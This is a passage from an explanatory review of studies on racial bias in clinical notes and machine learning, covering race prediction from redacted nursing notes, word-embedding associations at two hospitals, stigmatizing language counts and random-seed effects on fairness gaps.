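To find the racial words, the team trained a simple classifier to predict race from the original notes, read through the words it relied on most, and picked out those that named a race. The final list was "African-American", "African", "Black" and "Creole" for Black patients, and "Caucasian" and "White" for white patients. A program then deleted these words from every note, regardless of capitalisation or hyphenation. The Columbia notes still contained addresses and other private details, so the team also deleted telephone area codes and the names of places and hospitals that indicated race, including "harlem",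 "brooklyn" and "jamaica".

Adam and colleagues' list omits some words that could count as racial. The words "russian", "hebrew" and "baptist" stayed in the notes, and all three were strong predictors. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of redacted police reports, instructs a language model to flag any specific race, ethnicity, language or nationality that the redaction missed, but to ignore phrases such as "black hoodie". By that standard, leaving in "russian" would be a redaction failure. The list also omits "AA", which some clinicians use for African American, although Adam and colleagues would probably have noticed if the classifier had relied on it heavily.

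### How well the classifiers did

Three of the four classifiers used a "bag of words", which records the words in a text but ignores their order. The team merged each patient's notes into one document and gave its words to two classifiers. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each word, and XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The third, an ensemble, learned how best to combine the other two.

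The fourth was SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, which *Hurtful Words* had also started from. The team avoided ClinicalBERT because its training data included the MIMIC notes. SciBERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, so it classified each note separately, and the team counted a patient as Black if SciBERT had predicted "Black" for any one note. This rule makes a "Black" prediction more likely for patients with longer stays, because they have more notes. The Boston patients had about 24 notes each on average. If SciBERT wrongly labelled 5 percent of white patients' notes "Black", and its errors were independent, the rule would count 71 percent of white patients with 24 notes as Black. Errors on the same patient's notes are surely related, so the real effect would be smaller.

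The ensemble did best at both hospitals, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Each figure is an average over ten random splits of the patients, with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. In Boston, logistic regression alone scored 0.78 and XGBoost 0.81, and adding word pairs to the single words made almost no difference. The team did not run SciBERT on the Columbia notes because they had to stay on a private server that lacked the necessary hardware.

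Word counts therefore predicted race better than a language model did. Even without the six racial terms, nursing notes contain enough information to separate Black from white patients fairly well. This result doesn't show that a language model trained for another purpose, such as predicting death, would encode race, because the team trained SciBERT specifically to predict race.

A classifier with an AUC of 0.83 is also far from reliably identifying an individual patient's race. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, it could correctly flag 75 percent of Black patients as Black while wrongly flagging 25 percent of white patients. In the Boston data, that would mean flagging about 2,100 Black patients and 6,300 white patients, so three out of four patients flagged as Black would be white.

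Adam and colleagues checked whether one illness or ward was behind the result:

| Patients | AUC, Boston | AUC, New York |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| With diabetes | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| With hypertension | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| With obesity | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Most other illnesses (top tenth) | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Fewest other illnesses (bottom tenth) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Medical intensive care | 0.81 | 0.75 |
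| Cardiac care | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Newborn intensive care | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Diabetes is more common among Black patients, so the word "diabetes" helps predict race in the full group. The word should be nearly useless among patients who all have diabetes, but the AUC hardly drops in that group. The same is true for hypertension. Differences in how common these illnesses are can explain only part of the result.

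The figures vary less in Boston than in New York, where they range from 0.71 to 0.82. For newborns, the two hospitals differ by ten points. The team trained and tested each classifier within a single hospital, so the results show that race is predictable at both hospitals, but not that a classifier trained at one would work at the other.

### Which words pointed to race

The logistic regression's weights show which words it used to predict race, with positive weights pointing to Black patients and negative weights to white patients. The team listed the ten strongest predictors of each race at each hospital, and the two hospitals' 20-word lists share only eight words.

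| Word | Weight, Boston | Weight, New York |
|---|---|---|
| mongolian | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| sickle | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| asthma | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| htn (hypertension) | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| russian | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| reddened | −0.44 | −0.18 |
| ecchymotic (bruised) | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| pale | −0.11 | −0.20 |

Some of these terms have an innocent explanation. Sickle cell disease, asthma and hypertension are more common in Black patients. "Mongolian" almost certainly comes from "Mongolian spot", an old name for a bluish birthmark that is more common in babies with darker skin. It had by far the largest weight in Boston, but it can't explain the overall result, because the classifier did as well on adult wards as on newborns.

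The link between "Russian" and white patients reflects who lives near the hospitals, where Russian-speaking patients mostly record their race as white. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found the same link in three newer language models, with "Russian" or "Moscow" among the words they tied most closely to indirect mentions of white patients in MIMIC-III. "Kosher" and "hebrew" were associated with white patients only in New York, where "baptist" and "bible" were associated with Black patients.

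The New York list also includes "hearing" and "hypothyroidism" as signs that a patient is white. These may partly be signs of age, since hearing loss and thyroid disease are more common in older people and the team did not match the two groups on age.

The skin words are the most worrying, because patients of any race can bruise, turn pale or develop red skin over a pressure point, and intensive care patients who can't move are at particular risk of skin damage. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing these signs in Black patients, though they say their analysis can't establish this. They cite reviews that found few pictures of darker skin in dermatology textbooks. Nurses might instead notice the same injury on darker skin but describe it with a word other than "reddened", in which case the care would be equal. That explanation works less well for "bruising" and "rash", which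 don't name a colour but in Boston also predicted that a patient was white. A better test would be to compare the earlier notes of Black and white patients who later developed pressure sores, because both groups would be known to have had the injury.

Mentions of family differ too. In Boston, the word "husband" predicted that a patient was white, partly because more of the white women were married. Among married women, "husband" still appeared in the notes of 64 percent of white patients and 50 percent of Black patients, while "family members" appeared in the notes of 14 percent and 22 percent, respectively. These differences could arise because nurses describe the same relatives differently or because different relatives visit.

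The team treated "difficult" as a possible sign of a negative attitude. It appears in the notes of 27.9 percent of Black and 24.9 percent of white patients in Boston, and they called the more frequent use of phrases such as "very difficult" for Black patients concerning. Their own counts weaken this reading:

| Phrase | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| very difficult | 4.94% | 3.87% |
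| very difficult to | 3.28% | 2.27% |
| difficult to obtain | 2.33% | 1.43% |
| difficult to arouse | 1.91% | 1.92% |
| difficult stick | 2.40% | 1.09% |

The "very difficult" row includes every patient whose notes contain "very difficult to". Subtracting the "very difficult to" row leaves the 1.66 percent of Black patients and 1.60 percent of white patients whose notes contain "very difficult" but never followed by "to". So nearly all of the racial difference in "very difficult" comes from "very difficult to", which often introduces a task, such as finding a vein or understanding speech. "Difficult stick", which means a patient whose veins are hard to get a needle into, shows the largest relative difference in the table.

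"Demanding" is better evidence, because it nearly always describes the person. In New York it appeared in the notes of 1.2 percent of Black patients and 0.5 percent of white patients. Other research has found similar differences. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, for example, found higher odds of stigmatizing language in notes about Black patients. But the word is rare. "Very demanding" appeared in the notes of 0.24 percent of Black patients, or about 14 people.

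The team concluded that SciBERT may have learned a related association between praise for a family and white patients. They took part of a note about a Black patient, which SciBERT had classified correctly, and added a line from a white patient's note that included the words "Loving and caring". SciBERT changed its prediction to white, and they saw this in several cases. A neutral line from the same white patient's note would have been a useful control, since some other feature of the added text could have changed the prediction.

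### Deleting more words

If a few words carried most of the information, a longer deletion list would solve the problem. Adam and colleagues tried this on the Boston notes with the ensemble:

| Words removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Racial terms only | 0.83 |
| Also common skin terms | 0.76 |
| Also the 25 strongest predictors of each race | 0.73 |

The classifier initially scored 0.33 above chance. Removing the skin terms reduced that margin by about a fifth, and removing the 50 most predictive words reduced it by less than a third. The remaining words can convey the same information as the missing ones. A program that deletes "sickle" still leaves mentions of the painkillers, blood transfusions and chest complications that nurses record for patients with sickle cell disease. Deleting those mentions as well would remove information that a model needs to predict patients' outcomes.

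Redaction also fails to hide other traits, such as where a patient lives. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, fine-tuned BERT on 222,949 notes from a New York hospital after a standard program had removed names, addresses and other identifiers. They did not test race, but BERT predicted a patient's borough with an AUC of 0.78 from the redacted notes, only slightly below the 0.83 it reached with the originals. The diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59, so most of the information about where patients lived must have come from other details in the notes.

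### Forty-two physicians

Adam and colleagues also tested whether physicians could predict race from the redacted notes, as the classifiers had. They recruited 42 physicians by email and showed each the same ten redacted notes from MIMIC, five about Black patients and five about white patients. The physicians guessed each patient's race and rated their confidence from 1 (a complete guess) to 5.

They were right 54 percent of the time, and they described about 75 percent of their answers as complete guesses. They correctly identified 70 percent of the white patients but only 37 percent of the Black patients, so they answered "white" about two thirds of the time. That was a sensible default because 90 percent of the study's patients at that hospital were white.

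The physicians also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would produce. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, two people who each answer "white" two thirds of the time will agree on about 55 percent of notes by chance, and a kappa of 0.05 raises that to about 58 percent.

The test doesn't support Adam and colleagues' conclusion that models can detect race where human experts can't, because they chose the ten notes according to how the model had done on them. The model had classified four correctly and four incorrectly, and was unsure about the other two. It therefore did no better than chance on these notes, and the physicians' 54 percent was slightly higher.

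The comparison was uneven in other ways too. The ensemble used all the nursing notes from a patient's stay and had been trained on about 19,600 Boston patients labelled by race. The physicians saw one note per patient and had no practice. Because there were only ten notes, one or two unusual ones could also shift the average noticeably, however many physicians answered. A fair comparison would give both sides the same randomly chosen patients and let the physicians study some labelled examples first.

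The test does show that race is not obvious to a physician reading a redacted note. This matters if doctors are meant to supervise a model by checking which words it relied on. A doctor who sees "reddened" highlighted in a risk prediction would probably take it for a clinical sign, and would have no reason to suspect that it also carries information about race.

### Passing on a biased treatment decision

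A classifier that can predict race does no harm by itself, so for the third part, Adam and colleagues simulated a situation in which it could lead to harm. They took the notes of all 2,014 Black adults in their MIMIC group and of 2,014 white adults, and randomly assigned half of the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They then made up biased treatment decisions. For example, with a gap of ten percentage points, 80 percent of eligible white patients and 70 percent of eligible Black patients received the treatment.

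The team trained a logistic regression to predict these decisions from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition. Although race was not an input, the model recommended the treatment less often for Black patients. A 10-point gap in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points. The team repeated the simulation 100 times for each gap size.

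They attribute the shrinkage to the model's imperfect knowledge of race. A short calculation, which is an illustration and not part of their paper, makes this more exact. Among eligible patients, the made-up decision depended only on race and chance, so the notes could help to predict it only by revealing race. The best possible estimate for an eligible patient is

P(treated) = rate for Black patients + training gap × P(white, given the notes)

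If the notes make it certain that the patient is white, the estimate is the white rate of 80 percent. If they make it certain that the patient is Black, it is 70 percent. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

passed-on gap = training gap × (average P(white) for white patients − average P(white) for Black patients)

Suppose the probability of being white, as predicted from the notes, averages 0.65 for white patients and 0.35 for Black patients. The average estimates are then 76.5 and 73.5 percent, so 3 points of the 10-point gap remain. The gap would stay at 10 points if the notes revealed race perfectly and fall to zero if they revealed nothing about it.

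The measured AUC for race implies a similar figure. With bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of Black and white patients, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a difference of about 0.33 between the two groups' averages. That would turn 10 points into 3.3 and 30 points into 10, close to the simulation's results. The match may be partly luck, because the 0.83 came from a stronger classifier trained on more patients.

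The formula also shows that the result depends heavily on the ratio of Black to white patients. The simulation used equal numbers. With one Black patient for every ten white ones, as among the hospital's adults, the model would start with a high probability that any patient is white, and under the same assumptions it would reproduce a little under a fifth of the gap.

Applying a cut-off could change the result far more. The formula compares average probabilities, but a hospital needs a yes-or-no recommendation. In the 80 and 70 percent example, every eligible patient's estimate lies between 0.70 and 0.80. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would recommend treatment for all of them, eliminating the gap. With a cut-off of 0.75, it would recommend treatment only for patients whose notes suggested they were more likely white than Black. At an AUC of 0.83, that would be about 75 percent of white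 patients and 25 percent of Black patients, a gap of 50 points compared with 10 in the training data. The simulation therefore does not show that models always reduce the bias they learn.

Adam and colleagues created the bias themselves, so they knew its exact size and could be sure that it had reached the model through the notes, which isn't possible with real treatment records. But the simulation can't show how biased any hospital's decisions are, or that a model in use has this problem. Because the condition was random, the model also had nothing legitimate to learn from the notes. In real records, symptoms and test results explain much of who gets treated, and a model may rely on them more than on faint signs of race.

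A proxy can also carry a racial gap into a model's output even if the model cannot predict race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that language models treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of a more serious case. White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than equally sick Black patients, so the models may rate white patients as more urgent. Both this route and the inference of race from notes support the conclusion of *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) that removing race from a model is not enough when its training data reflect past bias.

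### Newer models and other records

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with a newer model in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They gave discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model, and trained probes on its representations to predict which of five racial groups a patient belonged to. The groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. A probe that used the average of the model's representations of all the tokens was right about 32 percent of the time. Unlike Adam and colleagues' experiment, this provides evidence that race is encoded in a language model that nobody had trained to predict it. Liu and colleagues withheld the race entry in the patient's record but did not delete racial words from the notes, so their experiment does not repeat Adam and colleagues' redaction test.

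Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on clinicians' summaries of the hospital stay. A word-counting classifier reached an average AUC of 0.66 and a fine-tuned ClinicalBERT reached 0.62, so counting words again did better than a language model. The 0.66 is much lower than Adam and colleagues' 0.83, but the tasks differ. Liu and colleagues' AUC compares each racial group with the other four combined, so it has the same grouping problem as Boag's study. A summary is also much shorter than the nursing notes from a whole stay.

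*Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* predicted race from sleep-related keywords alone in 111,078 notes about children, with an average AUC of 0.72. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found internal features of the Gemma 2 models that individually predict race.

Race can be predicted without any text. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from intensive care units across the United States. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 white patients of similar age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness, a precaution Adam and colleagues had not taken. XGBoost separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.74.

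Most of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Its readings vary with skin colour. When the researchers left out blood pressure, the AUC was still 0.72, but it fell to 0.60 when they also replaced the oximeter's readings with oxygen levels measured through a tube in an artery. The median oximeter reading was 99 percent for Black patients and 98 percent for white patients, while the arterial readings differed by only 0.2 points.

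These results were unstable too. Logistic regression scored 0.73 with the oximeter readings but only 0.61 with the full set of vital signs, which included those readings. The XGBoost model that had scored 0.74 overall did no better than chance among patients with heart failure.

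## Word associations in intensive care notes at two hospitals

*Measuring Implicit Bias in ICU Notes Using Word-Embedding Neural Network Models* (Cobert, Mills and colleagues, 2024) used word embeddings to compare the contexts in which clinicians at two hospitals use racial words. The notes were about critically ill adults at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, from 2001 to 2012, and at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), from 2012 to 2022. In the Boston notes, terms for Black patients were closer to words about violence than terms for white patients were, but in the San Francisco notes they were further away.

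### Measuring how close two words are

Cobert and colleagues used word2vec to train word embeddings, also called word vectors. Like BERT, word2vec learns by predicting words from their neighbours. BERT computes a new representation each time a word appears, but word2vec gives each word a single vector, so "violent" has the same vector in "violent overnight" and "not violent overnight". *Lexical associations can characterize clinical documentation trends related to palliative care* (Yang, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, applied the method to notes about cancer.

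Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. Real vectors often have hundreds of numbers, but invented ones with two are enough to show the method:

| Word | Vector | Length | Cosine similarity with "violent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| violent | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.0 |
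| African-American | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 |
| Caucasian | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 |

For "African-American", the products add up to 4 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 8, and dividing by 5 × 2 gives 0.8. Doubling the vector to (8, 6) would not change the result, because only the direction matters. Vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite ones score −1. Unrelated words normally score around 0, although Yang and colleagues suggest that such words, for example a cancer and a syringe, would score close to −1.

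A similarity score is hard to interpret without others from the same model. Yang and colleagues' most similar pair of cancer and palliative care terms, "metastatic" and "palliation", scored only 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the year. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, which applied word2vec to entries in medical records, diabetes and hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) scored 0.82, although they are different conditions, because they appear in similar records.

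Two words can also be close without ever appearing together. Yang and colleagues describe similarity as how easily one word could replace another in its context. "Calm" and "agitated" may have similar vectors because both fit in "patient was ___ overnight". So "African-American" could be close to "violent" even if clinicians never called Black patients violent, because both words may tend to come before "man" or "patient". Comparing Black with white descriptors reduces this problem, since "Caucasian" fits in the same place, but only if clinicians use the two terms in the same parts of a note.

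### The reversal

Cobert and colleagues compared racial and ethnic descriptors, such as "African-American", with single stigmatizing words and with four groups of words related to violence, passivity, noncompliance and nonadherence. Besides the reversal for violent words, they found that Black descriptors in the San Francisco notes were closer than Latinx descriptors to words for passivity and noncompliance. This result does not show how Black and white descriptors compared on those words. *Can We Identify Implicit Bias in Clinical Notes* (Cobert, 2024), a one-page summary of the study, concludes that the associations are "not stable across time and geography".

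The reversal is in the difference between two similarities, and a change in either one could have caused it. In a hypothetical example, Black descriptors have a similarity of 0.20 with violent words at both hospitals, while white descriptors have a similarity of 0.15 in Boston and 0.25 in San Francisco. The difference changes sign even though the similarity for Black descriptors stays the same.

The choice of words also matters. Yang and colleagues at first counted "pc" as an abbreviation for palliative care, then dropped it because clinicians seemed to use it for patient care in general. Racial terms carry a greater risk of ambiguity. Clinicians also use "white" to describe blood cells and sputum and "black" to describe stools, and word2vec combines all the uses of a word into one vector. "African-American" and "Caucasian" avoid this problem but leave out patients whose clinicians recorded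 their race as "black" or "white".

### Hospital or period?

The most obvious explanation is that clinicians in the two cities wrote differently about race. But the notes also come from different decades:

| | 2001–2012 | 2012–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | analysed | not analysed |
| UCSF | not analysed | analysed |

Any difference between the two filled cells could come from the hospital, the period or both. The only shared year, 2012, hardly helps to separate these explanations because UCSF was introducing a new electronic record system. Yang and colleagues left that year out of their own study because its data were incomplete and hard to interpret.

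Associations can change within one hospital system in less than a decade, although the example here does not involve racial terms. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of UCSF inpatient notes from 2013 to 2020, using more than 28 million notes. The similarity between "palliation" and terms for metastatic cancer fell significantly over the period, while the changes for three related words were not significant.

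How often clinicians use negative language can also change over time without a change in the racial gap. *Negative Patient Descriptors*, the study of a Chicago medical centre, found that notes written after 1 March 2020 had 18 percent lower odds of containing a negative description. It found no significant change in the gap between Black and white patients after that date. A general move towards politer notes would therefore not be enough to explain a reversal.

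Documentation habits vary by hospital and period. Clinicians copy much of their text from earlier notes, and *Negative Patient Descriptors* cites research finding that they typed only 18 percent of the text in inpatient progress notes by hand. If ten later notes repeat one clinician's remark about a violent patient, word2vec trains on it eleven times. A form with the word "violent" printed on it could have a similar effect. Clinicians may also soften their language when they expect the patient to read it. UCSF began applying a federal rule on prompt online access to records in March 2021, too late for the rule to have influenced the Boston notes.

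The patients also differed. Words about violence can describe hostile behaviour, an assault that brought someone to hospital, or confusion caused by an illness. An embedding trained on all of a hospital's notes cannot adjust for diagnosis. Researchers could train it on Black and white patients matched by illness and age, but they would have fewer notes to use.

To separate differences between hospitals from differences between periods, researchers would need notes for one of the empty cells in the table. MIMIC-IV has later notes from Beth Israel Deaconess but no nursing notes, so comparing them with the older intensive care notes would mix a change of period with a change in note type. A fair comparison would use the same type of note from both hospitals in the same years. Yang and colleagues, who also had notes from only one system, call for notes from other systems over the same period.

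### Few mentions and chance

The descriptors' vectors may rest on few patients. Cobert, Espejo and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Mentions of Race and Ethnicity in Notes*, examined 292,457 intensive care notes on 5,573 UCSF patients from 2012 to 2020. Their percentages imply the following numbers of patients whose race or ethnicity appeared in the notes:

| Recorded race or ethnicity | Patients | Share with a mention | Patients with a mention |
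|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,225 | 9.1% | about 293 |
| Black | 491 | 20.8% | about 102 |
| Latinx | 860 | 10.9% | about 94 |
| Asian | 997 | 4.4% | about 44 |

The embedding study covered two more years, so it probably had somewhat more patients, but a few patients with long stays and heavily copied notes could still strongly influence the vector for "African-American". The patients whose notes use the term are also not a random sample. If clinicians are more likely to mention race when a patient is in conflict with staff, the vector will reflect those patients rather than Black patients in general.

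Training adds further chance variation because word2vec starts from random vectors and adjusts a rare word's vector only a few times. A single trained model does not show how much its vectors might vary. *The impact of the #MeToo movement on language at court* notes that training word2vec on court opinions from each quarter of the year yields one vector per period and no standard error.

Yang and colleagues estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeating a calculation on random resamples of the data. The intervals were narrow for the full set of notes. When the team used only notes from patients diagnosed with metastatic cancer, the intervals widened, the scores varied more from year to year, and none of the trends was significant.

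A bootstrap that resamples whole patients and retrains the model each time would capture both the influence of individual patients and the randomness of training. A bootstrap that resamples the words in a group, using a model trained once, would capture neither. The first kind could show whether the reversal is larger than chance would produce, but not whether the hospital or the decade was responsible.

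### Counting stigmatizing language by recorded race

Other researchers have counted stigmatizing language in notes about patients of each recorded race, which is closer to asking whether clinicians describe Black patients differently. The largest such study is Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, with 13,065,081 notes on about 1.5 million patients. The odds in the table compare Black with white patients after adjustment for other characteristics:

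| Study | Setting | Language counted | How common | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Negative Patient Descriptors* | Chicago, 2019–2020 | 15 negative descriptions | 8.2% of patients | 2.54 (1.99–3.24) |
| Beach and colleagues | Mid-Atlantic health system, 2016–2023 | Terms undermining credibility | 0.82% of notes | 1.29 (1.27–1.32) |
| *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* | Two north-eastern hospitals, 2017–2019 | Four broad categories | 49.3% of patients | 1.22 (1.09–1.37) |

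All three results point in the same direction, unlike the results for violent words at the two hospitals. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatizing language in 2.5 percent of 48,651 admission notes. It was more frequent in notes about Black patients for every medical condition studied.

The size of the gap is much less consistent, but the studies differ in too many ways to clearly attribute this to the hospital. They count different words in different kinds of notes, and some report frequency per patient and others per note. Definitions alone can change the frequency greatly. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* cites emergency department figures of 53 to 81 percent, depending on the racial group.

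The Chicago researchers labelled 6,818 sentences and trained a classifier to separate negative uses of a word from other uses. It had to distinguish a patient who "has been poorly compliant" from one who "has been compliant", and both from a "non-compliant balloon", which is a medical device. A word embedding blends all three uses. The gap in Chicago remained after the researchers excluded patients with delirium, substance use or mental illness, with an odds ratio of 2.88.

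Beach and colleagues looked for language that casts doubt on what patients report, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian", a phrase for someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness. They also used a classifier to check the context, so "He insists he has stopped drinking" counted as doubt, but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" did not.

Such language was rare. By the study's counts, it appeared in about 10.9 of every 1,000 notes about Black patients and 7.2 of every 1,000 about white patients. (The percentages printed beside those counts, 1.18 and 0.76, are slightly too high.) The raw odds ratio was 1.55. It fell to 1.29 after adjustment for factors including age, insurance, substance use, mental illness and hospital department, so differences in patients and settings explain a good part of the raw gap. Language supporting a patient's credibility, such as "good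 historian", was even rarer, and the odds of it appearing were 18 percent lower in Black patients' notes.

Most terms of doubt were more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about other patients, but terms for drug-seeking were less common. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid the drug-seeking terms for Black patients because they know the stereotype. Results for other groups also varied by measure. Compared with white patients' notes, Hispanic patients' notes had lower odds of containing language casting doubt on the patient's sincerity (odds ratio 0.88) but higher odds of containing language casting doubt on their ability to give a medical history (1.20). The second ratio was below 1 before adjustment. A researcher who grouped all these terms could get a different result by adding or dropping a few.

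The study used 13 million notes, so the interval around 1.29 is very narrow. It accounts for chance variation in which notes the study included, but not for differences between health systems, because all the notes came from one system. The true figure at another hospital could easily fall outside the interval.

*Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, a study of 18,646 birth admissions, found stigmatizing language in the notes of 54.9 percent of Black patients and 46.7 percent of white patients. The odds were 39 percent higher for Black patients before adjustment, 22 percent higher after adjusting for demographic factors, and 16 percent higher after also adjusting for details of the birth. The abstract's figure of 25 percent applies only to patients who stayed less than three days.

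The gap in the birth study is hard to interpret. The study's categories are broad, and its examples of "difficult patient" language include "Complained of itching on palms/soles", which many readers would take as an ordinary symptom. Positive language was also more common for Black patients, with 18 percent higher odds after adjustment for demographic factors. Both kinds of language would be more frequent if clinicians simply wrote more about Black patients. The race labels are also uncertain, because 45 percent were missing and the researchers estimated those from names and addresses.

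These counts do not contradict the San Francisco result. They group patients by the race in their records, while the embeddings, like Soetan's fill-in-the-blank scores, depend on racial words in the text. Clinicians could use more negative language about Black patients while the racial words appear mostly in neutral opening lines. None of the three studies in the table focused on intensive care either. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) examined about 1.8 million critical care notes from one large US hospital, but measured what the notes were about. Physicians focused less on pain in notes about Black and Asian patients than in notes about white patients.

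### Using a model at another hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict violent incidents. The model averages the vectors of all the words in a note and uses the first number of the average as its score. With the invented vectors above, changing "Caucasian" to "African-American" raises that word's first number from 3 to 4. In a 200-word note, this raises the score by 0.005, which would matter only if the patient was close to a cut-off or the note repeated the word many times. In a model trained at a hospital with the opposite association, the same change would lower the score.

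If the second hospital uses the first hospital's model without retraining it, the model's vectors stay the same, however clinicians there use racial words. The effect on patients can still change, because it depends on how often those words appear. At UCSF, clinicians mentioned race for about a fifth of Black patients in intensive care. If a hospital printed race at the top of every note, the same association would affect every patient.

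Cobert and colleagues suggest that developers may need to remove bias actively, but when models are retrained on local notes, a correction designed for one hospital can worsen bias at another. In the earlier example, Black and white descriptors had similarities of 0.20 and 0.15 with violent words in Boston, so lowering the Black figure by 0.05 would close the gap. In San Francisco, the figures were 0.20 and 0.25, so the same correction would double the gap.

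If one model is trained on notes from both hospitals, opposite associations could partly cancel out. A test on the combined notes would then find little association, even though clinicians at each hospital used the words differently. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained on many years of notes at once can lose changes that happened during those years.

Beach and colleagues' classifier is an example of a model used away from the hospital where it was first trained. The researchers started with ClinicalBERT, which was trained on the Boston notes in MIMIC-III, and trained it further on labelled excerpts from two health systems. Its overall accuracy was 92 percent. They think it unlikely that its accuracy differed by race. Readers could check this by comparing its errors on excerpts about Black and white patients. A difference in accuracy could create or hide part of the gap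 that the classifier measures.

Cobert and colleagues warn that models trained on clinical notes could reinforce disparities in care, but their experiment measured word associations, not predictions. Mahendra, Luo and colleagues built prediction models for intensive care in *Impact of Different Approaches to Preparing Notes for Analysis*, and they call for more research on handling note writers' biases before hospitals use such models. For a model that moves between hospitals, that research would have to include patients from each hospital that uses it, because a fairness test in Boston cannot show how often clinicians in San Francisco write the words that affect the model's predictions.

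## Random seeds, small groups and unreliable fairness gaps

A gap between racial groups can change even when the hospital, the notes and the model design stay the same. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained the same classifiers on MIMIC-III notes many times, changing only the random seeds. Models with nearly the same overall AUC gave noticeably different results for particular patient groups. Many of those groups also had too few patients for an accurate estimate of their gaps.

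### What a seed changes

A seed fixes the starting weights of the added layer and the order of the training examples. Each batch shifts the weights a little, so a different order produces a different final model. Overall performance can stay the same because many combinations of weights fit the data about equally well.

Some of those combinations may work less well than others for a small group. If a group makes up 3 percent of patients, a ten-point fall in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, and a slight improvement among the other patients would offset that.

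Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested which source of randomness in training affects fairness gaps. They trained a small network to predict income from census records, varying only the starting weights in 50 runs and only the order of the data in another 50. Changing the order moved the gap between men and women much more than changing the starting weights did. Within a single run, the gap also jumped between consecutive passes through the data, while overall performance stayed fairly steady.

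A language model's fairness can vary with the random seed even when its accuracy barely changes. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of toxic comments, one model's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds while its fairness gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Using one fixed seed only hides this variation, and may not even make the run repeatable. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* found that fairness varied by up to 12.6 percent between runs with identical seeds, because of the software.

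### A thousand pairs of seeds

Amir and colleagues trained classifiers on representations from the ClinicalBERT model that Alsentzer and colleagues released. One task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, and the others were to recognise 25 conditions, such as shock and kidney failure. They drew 1,000 pairs of random seeds, with one seed in each pair setting the starting weights and the other setting the data order. For each pair, they subtracted the overall AUC from the separate AUCs for men, women, and white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

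Some runs failed outright, with an overall AUC of about 0.4, which is worse than guessing. A developer would throw those models away, so the more useful comparison covers only runs whose validation AUC was within 0.01 of the best. The approximate ranges in the plots, across all six groups, are:

| Task | Group AUC minus overall AUC, all runs | Near-best runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
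| Stroke and similar acute conditions | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | −0.3 to 0.2 | −0.20 to 0.10 |
| Diabetes with complications | −0.2 to 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.20 |

Discarding the poor models removed most of the spread for death in hospital, but for lung disease and diabetes, large differences remained among models a developer would have considered equally good. The ranges combine groups as well as runs, so part of each range may be a steady difference between groups.

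Amir and colleagues also repeated 29 of the 57 tasks from *Hurtful Words* with 100 seeds each. The table gives averages across seeds, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Share of those gaps favouring the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.5 ± 1.5 | 93% ± 22 |
| Black | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 38% ± 21 |
| Hispanic | 5.1 ± 1.6 | 8% ± 11 |
| Asian | 6.1 ± 1.5 | 54% ± 16 |
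| Medicare | 15.0 ± 2.0 | 94% ± 10 |

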